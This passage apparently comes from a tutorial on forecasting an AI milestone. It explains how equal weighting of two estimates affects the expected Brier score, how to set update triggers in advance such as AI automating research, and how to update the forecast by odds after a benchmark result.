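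Equal weights are a judgment, and someone convinced that the direct estimate had ignored rapid progress would report a higher probability. But compromising between the two estimates adds little to the expected Brier score. If the true probability is p and the forecaster reports r, the expected score is (r − p)² worse than the best possible. Reporting 0.21 adds 0.0016 if the true probability is 0.17 and 0.0012 if it is 0.245. Reporting one of the two estimates when the other is right adds 0.0056.

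**Later updates.** The forecaster should also decide in advance which news would change the forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends triggers such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research. METR (2025) used the same idea in a pilot survey, asking 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how much AI would speed up its own development if it achieved certain test results.

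In this example, the answer to the benchmark question can trigger an update to the forecast. Under the original mixture, a yes is 1.43 times as likely if the milestone is coming as if it isn't, and a no is 0.67 times as likely. Multiplying the odds of the final forecast by these ratios and converting back to probabilities gives 0.28 after a yes and 0.15 after a no.
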